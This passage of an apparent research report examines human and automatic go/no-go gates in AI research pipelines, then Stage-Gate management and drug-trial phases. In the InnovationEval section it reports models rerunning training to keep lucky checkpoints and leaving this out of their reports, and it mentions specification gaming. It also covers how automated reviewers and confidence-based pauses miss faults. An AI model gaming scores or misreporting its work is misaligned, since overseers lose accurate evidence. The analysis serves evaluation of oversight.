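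A feasible design didn't guarantee a good paper, though. Pre-Experiment runs were usually valid, but their mean quality was only 4.28 because nobody checked whether the later claims stayed within the evidence. The late half added that check, which kept the conclusions consistent with the measurements and the stated scope accurate. It produced some of the strongest individual papers, but it also had the fewest valid runs, 6 of 10, because advice on the write-up can't make up for an experiment that never worked.

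Topic T10 shows why the timing of human intervention matters. The task was to compare cross-validation strategies, which estimate how well a model will do on new data by repeatedly holding back part of the old data. Without human input, the pipeline planned and ran eight strategies and recorded zero bias and zero variance for all of them, which gave no basis for saying which was better. The pipeline still wrote the paper, and the paper passed the automatic number check, which could confirm that the zeros were real measurements from the log but not whether they answered the question.

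The script for the CoPilot run on the same topic included instructions to confirm that the strategies gave different results, that the slowest one fitted the time budget, and that the logs supported every claim in the paper. The finished paper reported nonzero differences across nine pipelines and stated its limitations. It scored 8.0, while the paper produced without human input scored 4.0.

One of the pipeline's own checks had flagged the identical conditions and the zero variance, but the run continued. A rule that stopped the run on that warning would have caught this fault without a person. The script also described the same fault that occurred in the run without input. If the team wrote the scripts after seeing how the autonomous runs failed, the scripts were based on information that a reviewer with only a plan to read would lack.

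CoPilot, which combines the two halves, produced 7 acceptable papers out of ten, compared with 3 for each half alone and 2 with no input. The team's account, that an early or a late mistake can ruin a paper, would explain this, since fixing only one of them isn't enough. With ten topics per mode, chance could also account for part of the difference.

### Advice and approval

When a reviewer at a gate sends work back for changes, the pipeline gets advice as well as a pause. The AutoResearchClaw experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. If the starting prompt for T02 had included the instruction to use 60 cells, the pipeline might have done as well without pausing. To test the effect of stopping, the team would need a mode that received all of CoPilot's advice at the start and never stopped.

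Other work with live people suggests that much of the benefit comes from the advice itself, and that the advice has to be specific. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an agent built benchmarks, which are sets of test problems, for other AI research agents. Low scores were good, provided that five automatic quality judges also approved the problems, because a benchmark on which the test models score near 100 is too easy to be useful. Muse Spark, a Meta model that both built and attempted the benchmarks, scored 90 on the one built without human direction. On a benchmark about replies to peer reviewers, it scored 84.4 when a person had stated the aim in one sentence, and 43.5 when a person had written a detailed specification and chosen the sources.

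An approval contains less information than that one sentence, so it would probably improve the work even less. The comparison is limited, though, because the undirected result comes from a single run in which the agent chose its own subject, and the detailed setting changed both the instructions and the sources.

Li and colleagues also tested help in the middle of a run, with a better control. One agent's benchmark had stopped improving after five rounds, with Muse Spark still scoring above 92. They split the run into two copies. One copy received three instructions on how to build the tasks, none of them about what to measure, and ended at 64.2. The other received no instructions and ended at 88.1. This is still only one pair of runs, but everything before the split was identical, unlike in AutoResearchClaw's separate runs.

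Even light suggestions can steer an agent. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) records the human interventions in one research programme on neural network design. When the work reached a plateau, people changed the brief to ask for bolder ideas and added five example directions. They didn't require the agent to follow any of these, but its later hypotheses included adaptations of all five. A reviewer who offers examples at a gate may therefore set the direction unintentionally.

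A simple count of interventions doesn't show any of this. *MatHarness* (2026), on a research system for computational materials science, instead sorts interventions by role. Its seven categories include corrections to a setup, a change of goal, a ban on a method, a ruling on a question the system can't settle, and a decision to stop, but not plain approval. Under that scheme, the T02 intervention was a correction to the experiment, while most of the 23 interventions in Step-by-Step would not appear at all because they only approved the output.

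The finished papers also suggest that nobody read the output at those approvals. The team audited 20 papers from Full-Auto and Step-by-Step. The abstract came before the title in all 20, and the export had turned figure captions into section headings in 17. The Step-by-Step script approved the export stage every time, though a person who opened the exported file would have seen either fault within seconds.

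### Why approving everything scored lower

The most surprising result in the table is that Step-by-Step scored two points lower than CoPilot. Step-by-Step covers all six of CoPilot's stages, and the team says every mode received the same input at the stages it covered. Step-by-Step should therefore have had all of CoPilot's advice plus 17 further interventions. According to the team, approvals at unimportant stages "add noise without information". But an approval that changes nothing shouldn't make a paper worse, and the team doesn't explain how it would.

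One possible reason is that the two modes differed in more than the number of stops. CoPilot also paused when the system was uncertain, which Step-by-Step did not need to do. The number of interventions is also unclear, because the results table gives 6 for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, while the accompanying text gives 19 and 29. The higher counts in the text may include uncertainty pauses or repeat visits to a stage after a refinement. If the text is right, people intervened in CoPilot much more often than its six points suggest.

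Run-to-run variation is another possible explanation, and the team's data allow a rough estimate of its size. In a separate test without human input, the team ran each topic three times and kept the best paper. The mean score rose from 4.03 to 5.62, higher than Gate-Only or Step-by-Step achieved in one attempt, although only 3 of the 10 papers reached the acceptance score. The team warns against comparing the two experiments directly, but the rise shows that a single run's score depends considerably on chance. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three runs averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so a rise of 1.6 points implies a standard deviation of about 1.9 points for one run.

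With that much variation, the difference between two modes would have a standard error of about 0.9 points. Gate-Only's 1.0-point lead over Full-Auto is well within the noise, as are the differences among all the modes other than CoPilot. CoPilot's 2.1-point lead over Step-by-Step is more than two standard errors, which would be fairly good evidence of a real difference if this were a single comparison chosen beforehand. But CoPilot is the best of seven modes, and the highest of several scores tends to be inflated by chance, so the evidence is weaker than that.

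The acceptance counts support the same conclusion. If the runs are treated as independent, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.65 for CoPilot's 7 acceptable papers against Step-by-Step's 5, and p = 0.07 for CoPilot's 7 against Full-Auto's 2.

Luck also seems to have affected how many runs were valid. Post-Experiment and Full-Auto worked identically, without human input, until stage 14, and most invalid runs failed because the experiments before that stage had left nothing to report. Yet Post-Experiment had 4 invalid runs and Full-Auto had 2.

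At the team's figure of $3 to $15 a run, three automatic runs cost $9 to $45 in model use. For topics this small, a researcher might do as well by rerunning the pipeline and picking the best paper as by giving 23 approvals, though picking the paper is still a human decision unless the researcher trusts the scores.

### How good the scores are

On T10, the scores of 4.0 and 8.0 came from stage 20, the pipeline's own quality check. If the team scored all 70 runs this way, the pipeline was grading its own work, and in some modes it did so just after the script had given advice at that same stage.

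The scores also don't reliably separate sound papers from unsound ones. When the team switched off the registry of measured numbers, the count of acceptable papers rose from 3 to 5 out of 10, but 3 of those 5 contained values that no experiment had produced. The scores are therefore a poor measure of whether human input improved the science, though they may still reflect how well a paper reads.

A larger test by the same team used stricter scoring and found a smaller benefit from human input. Two AI reviewers checked the code, execution and analysis on 25 topics against a list of criteria, up to the end of the experiment stage. AutoResearchClaw scored 0.596 out of 1 without human input and 0.648 in CoPilot mode, while the second version of The AI Scientist scored 0.419. Most of the advantage over The AI Scientist therefore came from the system's design. About four-fifths of the gain from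 human input came from the analysis of results, where the script could limit claims to what the evidence supported, and very little came from better code.

Outside scores for AutoResearchClaw are lower. In *PaperClaw*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a rival pipeline and use a language model to grade example papers from several systems. AutoResearchClaw's examples scored 4.3 out of 10 overall and 3.0 for experimental rigour, while PaperClaw's own scored 7.0. The grading was not neutral, since Ye and colleagues chose the rubric, and the examples differ in topic. Still, the gap between 4.3 and the earlier 7.27 is a reason not to read any of these numbers as an absolute measure.

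Ye and colleagues also scored one paper that PaperClaw wrote alone and one that it wrote with continuous human feedback, on different topics. Their table gives these papers 6.5 and 7.0 respectively, but their text reports a tie at 7.0. A third paper, from an automatic run that stalled before producing any results, got 3.0. They conclude that a person mainly helps by rescuing the weakest runs. In AutoResearchClaw's results, CoPilot had as many valid runs as Full-Auto but much better papers among them, which suggests that human help there improved the valid papers and did not rescue failed runs. With only three papers in one study and ten topics in the other, we can't tell which pattern is more typical.

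### Scripted and live reviewers

The team states that scripted interventions replaced live participants and that a study with real researchers would need an ethics review. With scripts, every mode gets the same expert and nobody's mood affects the results, but scripts also remove most of what makes gates difficult in practice.

The experiment has no waiting time because a script answers immediately. Unlike a live reviewer, the script doesn't get bored by the twentieth request, misread a plan, or reject a good hypothesis because it comes from a rival school of thought. A live reviewer can also stop a run by mistake, and the results table has no category for this. Step-by-Step may do worse with live reviewers than in the experiment, since people who must approve everything tend to stop checking, or it may do better, since a live reader might notice a misplaced abstract at stage 22.

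The results are therefore best understood as an estimate of how much good advice helps when it arrives on time. They don't show how often real researchers would give such advice, and neither did HLER's experiment.

### SmartPause: stopping only when uncertain

CoPilot's uncertainty pauses come from a feature called SmartPause. Under a fixed schedule, the pipeline stops at stage 9 whether the design is routine or bizarre. SmartPause stops only when the system's confidence is below its learned threshold, which falls as the researcher approves more work. The release notes for the software, aiming-lab's *AutoResearchClaw v0.4.0*, also list a feature that learns from the user's review patterns. (The modes in that release differ somewhat from those in the experiment: it has no Pre-Experiment or Post-Experiment mode, but does have a custom one.)

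Suppose the threshold for experiment designs is 80 percent and the system rates its next design at 70. It pauses, and the researcher approves the design. After ten such approvals the threshold might fall to 60, and the next design rated at 70 goes ahead without anyone seeing it. If the researcher was right all ten times, this saves the researcher some reading at little risk.

The saving depends on whether the system is less confident about flawed outputs. For example, a system might produce 100 outputs, 20 of them flawed, and pause on the 30 with the lowest confidence. If its confidence is informative, those 30 might contain 12 of the flawed outputs. An attentive reviewer would catch all 12, but the other 8 would pass without review. If its confidence is unrelated to its errors, the 30 would contain only about 6 flawed outputs, the same as if the researcher had picked 30 at random.

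T10 is the kind of error that pausing on uncertainty can miss. The code ran, the log was complete and every number in the paper matched it, so a confidence estimate built on those signals would have been high. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran another automated research system across more than ten scientific fields. In *Agon*, they classify its failures partly by how visible they are and leave those that automation can't catch to human judgement. Pausing on uncertainty works for failures that the system can at least suspect, but the rest require someone to look at a point that the system did not choose.

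Learning from approvals adds a second risk, because the record doesn't show whether the researcher read the designs before approving them. If the researcher approves designs without reading them, the system still treats the approvals as evidence that its designs are good and pauses less often. The researcher then sees fewer designs and has fewer chances to notice bad ones. Once the pauses at a stage stop, the system gets no new decisions there to correct its threshold.

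The experiment doesn't show how large this risk is. No mode used SmartPause alone, so its contribution to CoPilot's score is unknown. The team also describes CoPilot's script as including "auto-approve", which suggests that at least some pauses were approved automatically. A live version could reduce the risk by keeping a few fixed stops that the learned threshold can't remove, like CoPilot's six, and by occasionally pausing on an output it is confident about. If the researcher rejects that output, the system learns that its confidence was misplaced, which it can't learn from outputs nobody reviews.

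## When AI agents make the go/no-go decisions themselves

SmartPause lets a system decide when to ask a person. A developer can also let the system make the decision itself, using a second agent or a numerical test to determine whether the work continues. The AI Scientist ended its experiment stages this way. An automatic gate adds almost no delay, even at weekends. How well it decides seems to depend on how clearly someone can define success before the work begins.

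### Two unpublished papers, two rejections

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions with no such definition. They took the central research question from each of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public and asked an agent to write its own paper on it. The original authors graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would. Because the findings weren't online, the agents could not have looked them up or memorised them.

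One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect distribution shift, where new data differ from the training data, in models that make predictions from tables. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for model use, additional GPU credit and full web access.

The agents handled the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6, the lowest possible score.

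The authors had found the agents' opening ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The problems arose when the agents decided which ideas to keep. Each started with its most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on small, hand-picked or synthetic data, and gave up its most ambitious targets within ten hours. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. The other agent tried and rejected six approaches in fourteen hours, then spent the rest of the project arguing that the kind of detector it had sought could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper on that question, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because the failure of a few signals doesn't rule out all the others.

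In pilot runs, the agents committed to an idea too early, so the team added a gate. An agent couldn't start writing its paper for 48 hours unless a second agent rated its exploration as sufficient. Both agents still settled early. The gate controlled when writing began, but an agent could stop exploring long before that and spend the remaining time on the idea it had chosen.

The agents also had a reviewer, a separate agent that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. Across fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. But its reviews were only advice, and the agents that received them decided how to respond. They narrowed their claims and added caveats without reconsidering the data or the method, and neither started over. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another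 rejection.

A stricter rule that sent rejected projects back to exploration might have helped, but it would have needed a reviewer that can recognise good work. The experiment can't show whether this reviewer could, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

The usual human gates might not have helped much either. At a gate, a person decides whether work should continue, but these agents went wrong mainly by dropping ideas between the points where a person would normally check. In the lung-scan project, the agent might try a promising approach on forty scans, abandon it, and arrive at the experiment-launch gate with a safe but dull alternative. The reviewer there would see a sound plan. To notice that the agent had wrongly dropped the first approach, the reviewer would also need a list of the ideas it had abandoned and its evidence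 for abandoning them.

These findings rest on only two projects. The human reviewers may have marked the agents down because they knew that an AI system had written the papers and because they had already answered the same questions in their own way. However, the AI reviewers, which had no competing paper, also rejected the drafts. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Their setup required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have encouraged the negative-results paper.

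A rerun of the question on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software makes it less likely that the model or software caused the first attempt's failures. Whenever the agent stopped early, an outer loop gave it a fresh review and restarted it. The agent improved on the first attempt by using real data with a natural shift, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left when it began to scale up a solution. Its experiments were again too small, and its paper again made no new contribution.

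### FARS: a gate with no final rejection

Kirgis and colleagues' setup had no way to end a project without a paper, but this was a side effect of the design. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that developers at the company Analemma deliberately built with the same restriction. The system, whose name stands for Fully Automated Research System, takes broad research topics in AI and produces short papers, with no person involved between the idea and the manuscript.

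Its first automatic gate comes at the choice of problem. One agent drafts a proposal, a second criticizes it, and an evaluation agent accepts it, rejects it or asks for revisions. After repeated failures, a "circuit breaker" picks the best draft so far and sends it on. The breaker stops the system from revising forever, but it also means that no proposal has to end in this loop. Every proposal that leaves the loop becomes a paper.

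Repeated attempts would weaken the gate even without the breaker. Suppose an evaluator wrongly accepts a worthless proposal 20 percent of the time. If the system may submit five versions, each with the same independent chance of acceptance, the probability that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent, and the breaker raises it to 100 percent.

FARS has another gate after the main experiments, where it checks whether the evidence supports the hypothesis. If it doesn't, the system skips the follow-up analyses, which saves computing time, and writes up the negative result. This choice is defensible because journals publish too few negative results, and one of the better-rated FARS papers reports that a proposed fix for a language-model sorting method was not enough on its own. But a negative result only merits a paper if the question was worth asking, and passing the first gate doesn't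 guarantee that.

In its first public run, FARS wrote 166 papers in 417 hours and cost $186,000, or about $1,120 per paper, with both dollar figures approximate. Volunteers with reviewing experience and access to the code and logs then wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 6 is the acceptance mark, the average rating was 3.17, and no reviewer gave more than 6. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but fourteen of them had only one review, and the other two were among 95 papers with two or more.

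Ratings correlated more strongly with contribution scores (0.74) than with scores for soundness (0.65) or presentation (0.45). This is consistent with a system that executes ideas better than it selects them, although weak experiments drew the most complaints. Tang and colleagues don't report how many proposals passed only because of the breaker, so it is unclear how much of the low average the breaker explains.

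The human reviews can also be used to check automatic reviewers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that rates papers, gave the FARS papers an average score of 5.00, compared with a human average per paper of 3.23. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the same tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports although their other reviewers disagreed. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns that the tool "cannot be trusted in isolation". The tool scored only 1.8 percent of FARS papers at 6 or above, so a gate set at 6 would have passed very few, but a gate set at 4 or 5 would have passed many that people rated poorly. A team would need to calibrate the threshold against human judgments before relying on it.

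People kept one gate in FARS. Before the team submitted a small selection of papers to the preprint server arXiv, somebody checked each paper's facts, citations and consistency with its files. They left the idea, the experiments and the claimed contribution alone, so this adoption gate could catch false statements but wasn't meant for judging whether a paper was worth publishing.

### AutoResearch: stopping when the evidence is weak

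*AutoResearch* (2026), from EvoMap's Infinite Evolution Lab, describes a pipeline that can continue, revise, scale up or end a line of research, and can record a hypothesis as supported, falsified or inconclusive. The pipeline can also reject ideas from the start. When it tries to transfer a mechanism from one field to another, an agent may answer that there is no match, and a proposal needs approval from at least two of three AI reviewers.

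Once experiments begin in AutoResearch, the agent that judges a result has not seen the reasoning of the agent that produced it. It receives the hypothesis, the plan, the files and the criteria, and returns pass, partial or fail. Kirgis and colleagues' reviewer also started with a fresh context, but in AutoResearch a partial or fail verdict always requires the system to diagnose, revise or rerun the work before it may accept the claim. AutoResearchClaw, by contrast, carried on after one of its checks had flagged the meaningless zeros in its cross-validation study.

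The developers demonstrate the rule on a matrix multiplication task. The program had to finish within 200 milliseconds, stay within a set numerical error and vary by less than 20 percent over ten runs. The first version was fast and accurate, but its timings varied too much, so the gate failed it. The system then found that it had confused processor time, added up over several threads, with elapsed time. After the correction, it measured a stable 3.4 milliseconds.

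On three practice problems from the data science site Kaggle, the system chose a different way forward each time.

| Task | Measure | First result | Best result | Target | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | Accuracy | 0.822 | 0.843 | 0.830 | Scale up |
| House Prices | Error (lower is better) | 0.2008 | 0.1251 | 0.120 | Revise |
| Disaster Tweets | F1 score | 0.763 | 0.805 | 0.835 | Stop |

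The decision to stop work on Disaster Tweets looks reasonable, because the last changes had brought only marginal gains and the score was still well below the target. It could still have been wrong, since nobody continued the work to see whether the score would reach the target. The decision was also much easier than the ones Kirgis and colleagues' agents faced, because there was a score to compare with a target, while an agent looking for a new kind of detector had neither.

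The developers also audited each system's complete record on two tasks and counted confirmed problems. On a project about matching satellite images with captions, AutoResearch had 5, R&D-Agent 11, AutoResearchClaw 15, Agent Laboratory 18 and the original 2024 version of The AI Scientist 27. On matrix multiplication, AutoResearch had 4 and the others had between 5 and 8. It is plausible that AutoResearch produces fewer problems, but each comparison covers only one project, the team whose system did best ran the audit, and the counts weight trivial and fatal problems equally.

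AutoResearch's filter also rejects many ideas that nobody checks. In one week on a single server, the system generated about 2,584 ideas, of which 355 entered the queue for experiments, 22 were tested and 14 held up. The first cut removed more than 2,200 ideas based on language models' judgments. If those models all favor conventional ideas, they will reject unusual ones, and the record of successes won't show what was lost.

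### When the agent supplies the evidence

An automatic gate depends on the evidence it receives, much of which comes from the agent under review. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by their agents to misrepresent results, and the main agent caught all five cases in which subagents misreported findings.

Owen and Bye (2026) found otherwise in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which reports the first results of InnovationEval. This test, by the research organisation Epoch AI, measures whether an agent can invent a machine-learning technique that does as well as one from a recent human paper it has never seen. The human paper in this case introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat.

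Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and excluded out-of-scope gains, the figure fell to 15 percent, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Kirgis and colleagues say they left Fable 5 out of their own study because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research, so its result here warrants some caution.

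Fable 5 and Sol both made their results look better by rerunning nearly identical training and keeping the lucky runs. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol's report left them out. Any human or automated gate that compared the reported score with the baseline would have passed Fable 5's useless method.

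InnovationEval also documents a rare case in which outsiders can see that an agent was wrong to stop. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out after the SDPO paper, which was probably in their training data. Fable 5.1 began to implement the method but gave up after several negative experiments. The human paper had shown that the method works, so the agent probably implemented it incorrectly and drew the wrong conclusion from the failures. Astra rebuilt part of SDPO without mentioning it and got the highest score, though still below the original.

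This is a single task, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. Models still fall short in the newest results. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met its standard for an employee on real tasks from its own work. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* describes a new benchmark from Synthetic Sciences with 25 machine-learning research challenges. Five models scored below the target, although the agents had 12 hours and could devise their own experiments and measures of success. Neither test measures the decision to stop or continue separately.

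### Resemblance to human decisions

Another way to judge an agent's decisions is to compare them with those of human researchers. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 152 papers selected for oral presentation at ICLR 2026. For each paper, an agent had to propose an idea from the references and a broad topic, plan experiments from the human idea, and write a paper from the human findings. Each stage started from the human version, so an early mistake couldn't affect a later stage. A language model checked the output against a list of elements from the original, with a full match on every element scoring 1.

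| Stage | Average score |
|---|---|
| Idea, best of those generated for each paper | 0.29 |
| Idea, all generated | 0.15 |
| Experiment plan | 0.36 |
| Finished paper | 0.65 |

The agents often found the same broad problem as the human authors. The best ideas fully matched 42 percent of the checklist items about the problem but only 12 percent of those about the method. More than three-quarters of the generated ideas mainly combined parts of the supplied references. Ideas scored higher when people gave a narrower research direction, which fits Li and colleagues' finding in benchmark experiments that specific human direction matters more than general direction.

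The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that Si and colleagues chose because its training ended before the papers appeared. Newer models might score higher. The agent also could not tell which of its ideas would match, so the 0.29 depends on choosing the best idea afterwards by checking against the known answer.

A good idea can get a low score, because one research question can have several good answers and an agent that thought of something better than the human authors would lose points for it. Conversely, Kirgis and colleagues' agents began with hypotheses much like those of the human researchers and still produced papers that those researchers rejected. Si and colleagues measure whether an agent could stand in for a particular team without anyone noticing. A person deciding whether to remove a gate needs to know whether the agent's choices lead to sound and useful findings,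 and finding out requires someone to carry out the ideas that differ from the human ones.

### Where people can leave the loop

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that people should remove themselves from the loop wherever results are easy to measure. His tool autoresearch, which is unrelated to EvoMap's system of the same name, has an agent edit the training code of a small language model, run a short experiment and keep the change if the score improves. If each trial takes a few minutes, a person approving every one would greatly slow the search and have no information beyond the score.

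Good evidence supports his position. Kirgis and colleagues list several tasks with a fixed measure on which agents have beaten people, including a race to train a small language model as fast as possible. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports a similar result for training an image classifier quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes an agent doing part of a laboratory's real work. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), who co-wrote the Kirgis study, agree in their essay about it, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that companies already use agents productively to make AI systems more efficient, because efficiency is easy to verify. But they doubt that this kind of progress will spread to research as a whole.

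InnovationEval shows that a clear metric is not enough, because its agents exploited the random variation between runs. The image-classifier contest guards against this by running each solution 200 times. A developer can therefore remove people from a loop when the score captures what the developer wants, the test separates real gains from luck, the agent can't influence the scoring, and a bad change is easy to undo. Work on speeding up training code usually meets these conditions. The contest is also a warning about agents influencing the scoring, since the post's title describes Fable as leading at specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task while missing its purpose.

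The four gates in the lung-scan project meet these conditions to different degrees. Problem choice has no usable measure, because the value of a question becomes clear only after somebody has answered it, sometimes years later. An agent can score proposals for novelty or feasibility, as FARS and AutoResearch do, but these scores are predictions by a language model.

At experiment launch, software can measure the cost, confirm that the code runs and check that no patient's scans appear in both the training and the test data. It can also block any transfer of data to an outside service. It cannot measure whether the planned experiment would answer the research question, the point on which Kirgis and colleagues' agents did worst.

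Interpretation is most like Karpathy's case when the claim is a number. If the team only wants to know whether the classifier beats the old one on the unseen hospital's scans, a program can run that test once, with a threshold fixed beforehand, and accept the result. A score from one hospital is not enough to show that the classifier will work at hospitals in general.

People can measure whether adopting a change was the right decision only where they can try the change and easily reverse it. A team can start using faster training code, compare the results and switch back the same afternoon. A hospital can count the tumours its new classifier finds, but it learns about the ones the classifier missed only when the patients return.

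## Drug development: phases, regulators and the decision to stop a project

Drug companies also make decisions whose results appear only years later. According to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026), the median clinical development programme took 10 years in 2025. To limit losses from a bad choice, companies divide development into stages and decide before each one whether to fund it. Regulators, ethics boards and independent committees also make decisions along the way. The industry counts how many projects pass each stage, something few users of automated pipelines do.

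### Cooper's Stage-Gate system

The best-known version of the method comes from Robert Cooper, a management researcher at McMaster University in Canada, who designed it for new products of all kinds. In *The Stage-Gate Product Innovation System*, Cooper describes it as a map for taking a project from idea to launch and beyond, and cites surveys in which about 75 percent of US product developers used some form of it. It typically has five stages, each with a gate in front of it. The team usually scopes the idea first, then builds a business case, develops the product, tests it and launches it.

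At each gate, the team submits deliverables, such as a market study or a working prototype, and managers judge them against criteria they set earlier. The project must meet some criteria, such as safety and fit with the company's strategy, and is scored on others, such as market size. The managers can approve the project, kill it, put it on hold or send it back. They should control the staff and money for the next stage, so that approval comes with the resources to proceed. Cooper's *The Stage-Gate Idea to Launch System* therefore treats a gate as both an investment decision and a quality check.

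The financial reason for gates is that spending should rise only as uncertainty falls. If four stages cost $1 million, $4 million, $15 million and $80 million, a company that commits to all of them at the start risks $100 million on an untested idea. With a gate before each stage, it has spent only $20 million and seen the results of three stages when it decides whether to spend the last $80 million.

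Cooper's system lets a team return to an earlier stage or run tasks in parallel, as long as somebody still decides whether to fund the next step. In *Perspective*, a 2008 paper, he rejects the common view that the system is linear.

### Gates that stop too little or too much

Cooper complains that many companies carry too many projects, which take too long to reach the market and then often underperform. One of his remedies, according to InnovationManagement's *Dr Robert G Cooper*, is "Gates with Teeth", meaning reviews that actually end projects. *The PDMA Handbook of New Product Development* also criticizes firms that let weak projects run for too long.

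A gate that rarely stops projects delays them all, even when each approval looks harmless. If a department has 20 engineers and ten projects that each need 10 engineer-years of work, every project gets two engineers and takes five years. If the managers stop six of the ten, each of the others gets five engineers and takes two years. Managers who approve a mediocre project rarely see the delay it causes, because it affects the other nine.

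Sethi and Iqbal (2008), in *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products*, argue that rigorous review criteria at gates can restrict what a team learns and so damage the performance of novel products. Criteria fixed beforehand tend to hold a team to the plan it presented at the previous gate. That plan is probably about right for a new version of a familiar product, but a team making something customers have never seen often learns what they want only by building it and watching them use it, and may then need to change the plan.

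Some evidence from Japan fits this argument. Among firms that managed research in stages, neither setting milestones nor giving them more weight in the decision to continue made a measurable difference to the likelihood of product innovation. Firms that gave their researchers feedback from the interim reviews were more likely to innovate, and the link was stronger for products new to the market than for products new only to the firm. Firms that give feedback may be better managed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that feedback was the cause. But the result resembles the finding in AutoResearchClaw, where detailed advice seemed to matter more than approval.

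Cooper himself now thinks that many companies' reviews are too slow. In *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World* (August 2026), Cooper and Zhao argue that AI has shortened development cycles while firms still use decision systems built for a slower world. They want those systems to prioritize fast learning over perfect investment decisions.

### From candidate to approval

A drug project starts with many compounds, which researchers test on cells and animals. The company then nominates one as its candidate, a decision much like the choice of problem in the lung-scan project. The candidate goes through three phases of trials in people, and if it passes them, the company applies for approval. The table combines the phase descriptions in *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung* with success rates from Chancellor's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*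 (2024). The last column is calculated from those rates.

| Step | What the company tests | Share that succeeds, 2014–2023 | Left from 1,000 programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Safety and dose, generally in a few healthy volunteers | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase II | Effect, dose and safety in small groups of patients | 28.0% | 132 |
| Phase III | Effect at the treatment dose in larger groups of patients | 55.0% | 73 |
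| Application | The regulator reviews the evidence | 91.8% | 67 |

About 1 in 15 drug programmes reaches the market. The largest share stop in Phase II because it is often the first real test of whether the drug helps patients.

The overall success rate depends heavily on what one counts. Chancellor counts a drug separately for each disease, so a drug tried in four diseases and approved for one adds one success and three failures. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, counted each active ingredient once and looked only at 18 large firms between 2006 and 2022. Their average was 14.3 percent, about twice Chancellor's 6.7 percent. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) note in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* that many estimates come from industry-curated databases, which may have selection bias.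 Chancellor's employer, Citeline, owns and sells the database he used.

These rates also don't distinguish between drugs that trials showed don't work and working drugs that companies dropped because a rival's was better. Chancellor names a lack of market potential as a leading cause of discontinuation. The table therefore shows how often companies continued development, which is only loosely related to how many of the drugs were good.

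The Phase I success rate has fallen the most, from above 75 percent in 2006–08 to below 40 percent in 2021–23. According to Chancellor, this is because companies used to treat Phase I as a safety check but now enrol more patients, look for early signs of benefit and stop weak drugs there. If the stricter early decisions removed mostly weak drugs and nothing else changed, the drugs that got through should have done better in later phases, but success rates in Phases II and III fell too. Drugs may also have become harder to develop, since companies tackled the easier diseases first and competition has grown. Without a comparison group, these figures can't show how much of the fall is due to better decisions and how much to worse projects.

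### Two gatekeepers with different questions

A company's go/no-go decision and a regulator's permission often come close together, but they depend on different criteria. The company considers whether the next trial is worth its cost. Before a first trial, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers whether the trial would expose people to unreasonable risk. A drug with little chance of working can pass that review if the trial is safe enough.

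| Decision | Who makes it | Main question | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the next phase | The company | Is it worth the cost? | The project has no money and waits |
| Start the first human trial | FDA | Is the risk to participants acceptable? | The trial may start after 30 days |
| Run a trial at a hospital | An ethics board | Does the plan protect the participants? | The trial waits |
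| Sell the drug | FDA | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | The drug stays off the market |

To start a first human trial in the United States, a company files an investigational new drug application (IND) with its animal data, manufacturing methods and trial plan. The trial may begin 30 days after FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. In the report's terms, the default on silence is to proceed. Reviewers who don't finish in time lose the chance to stop the trial before it starts.

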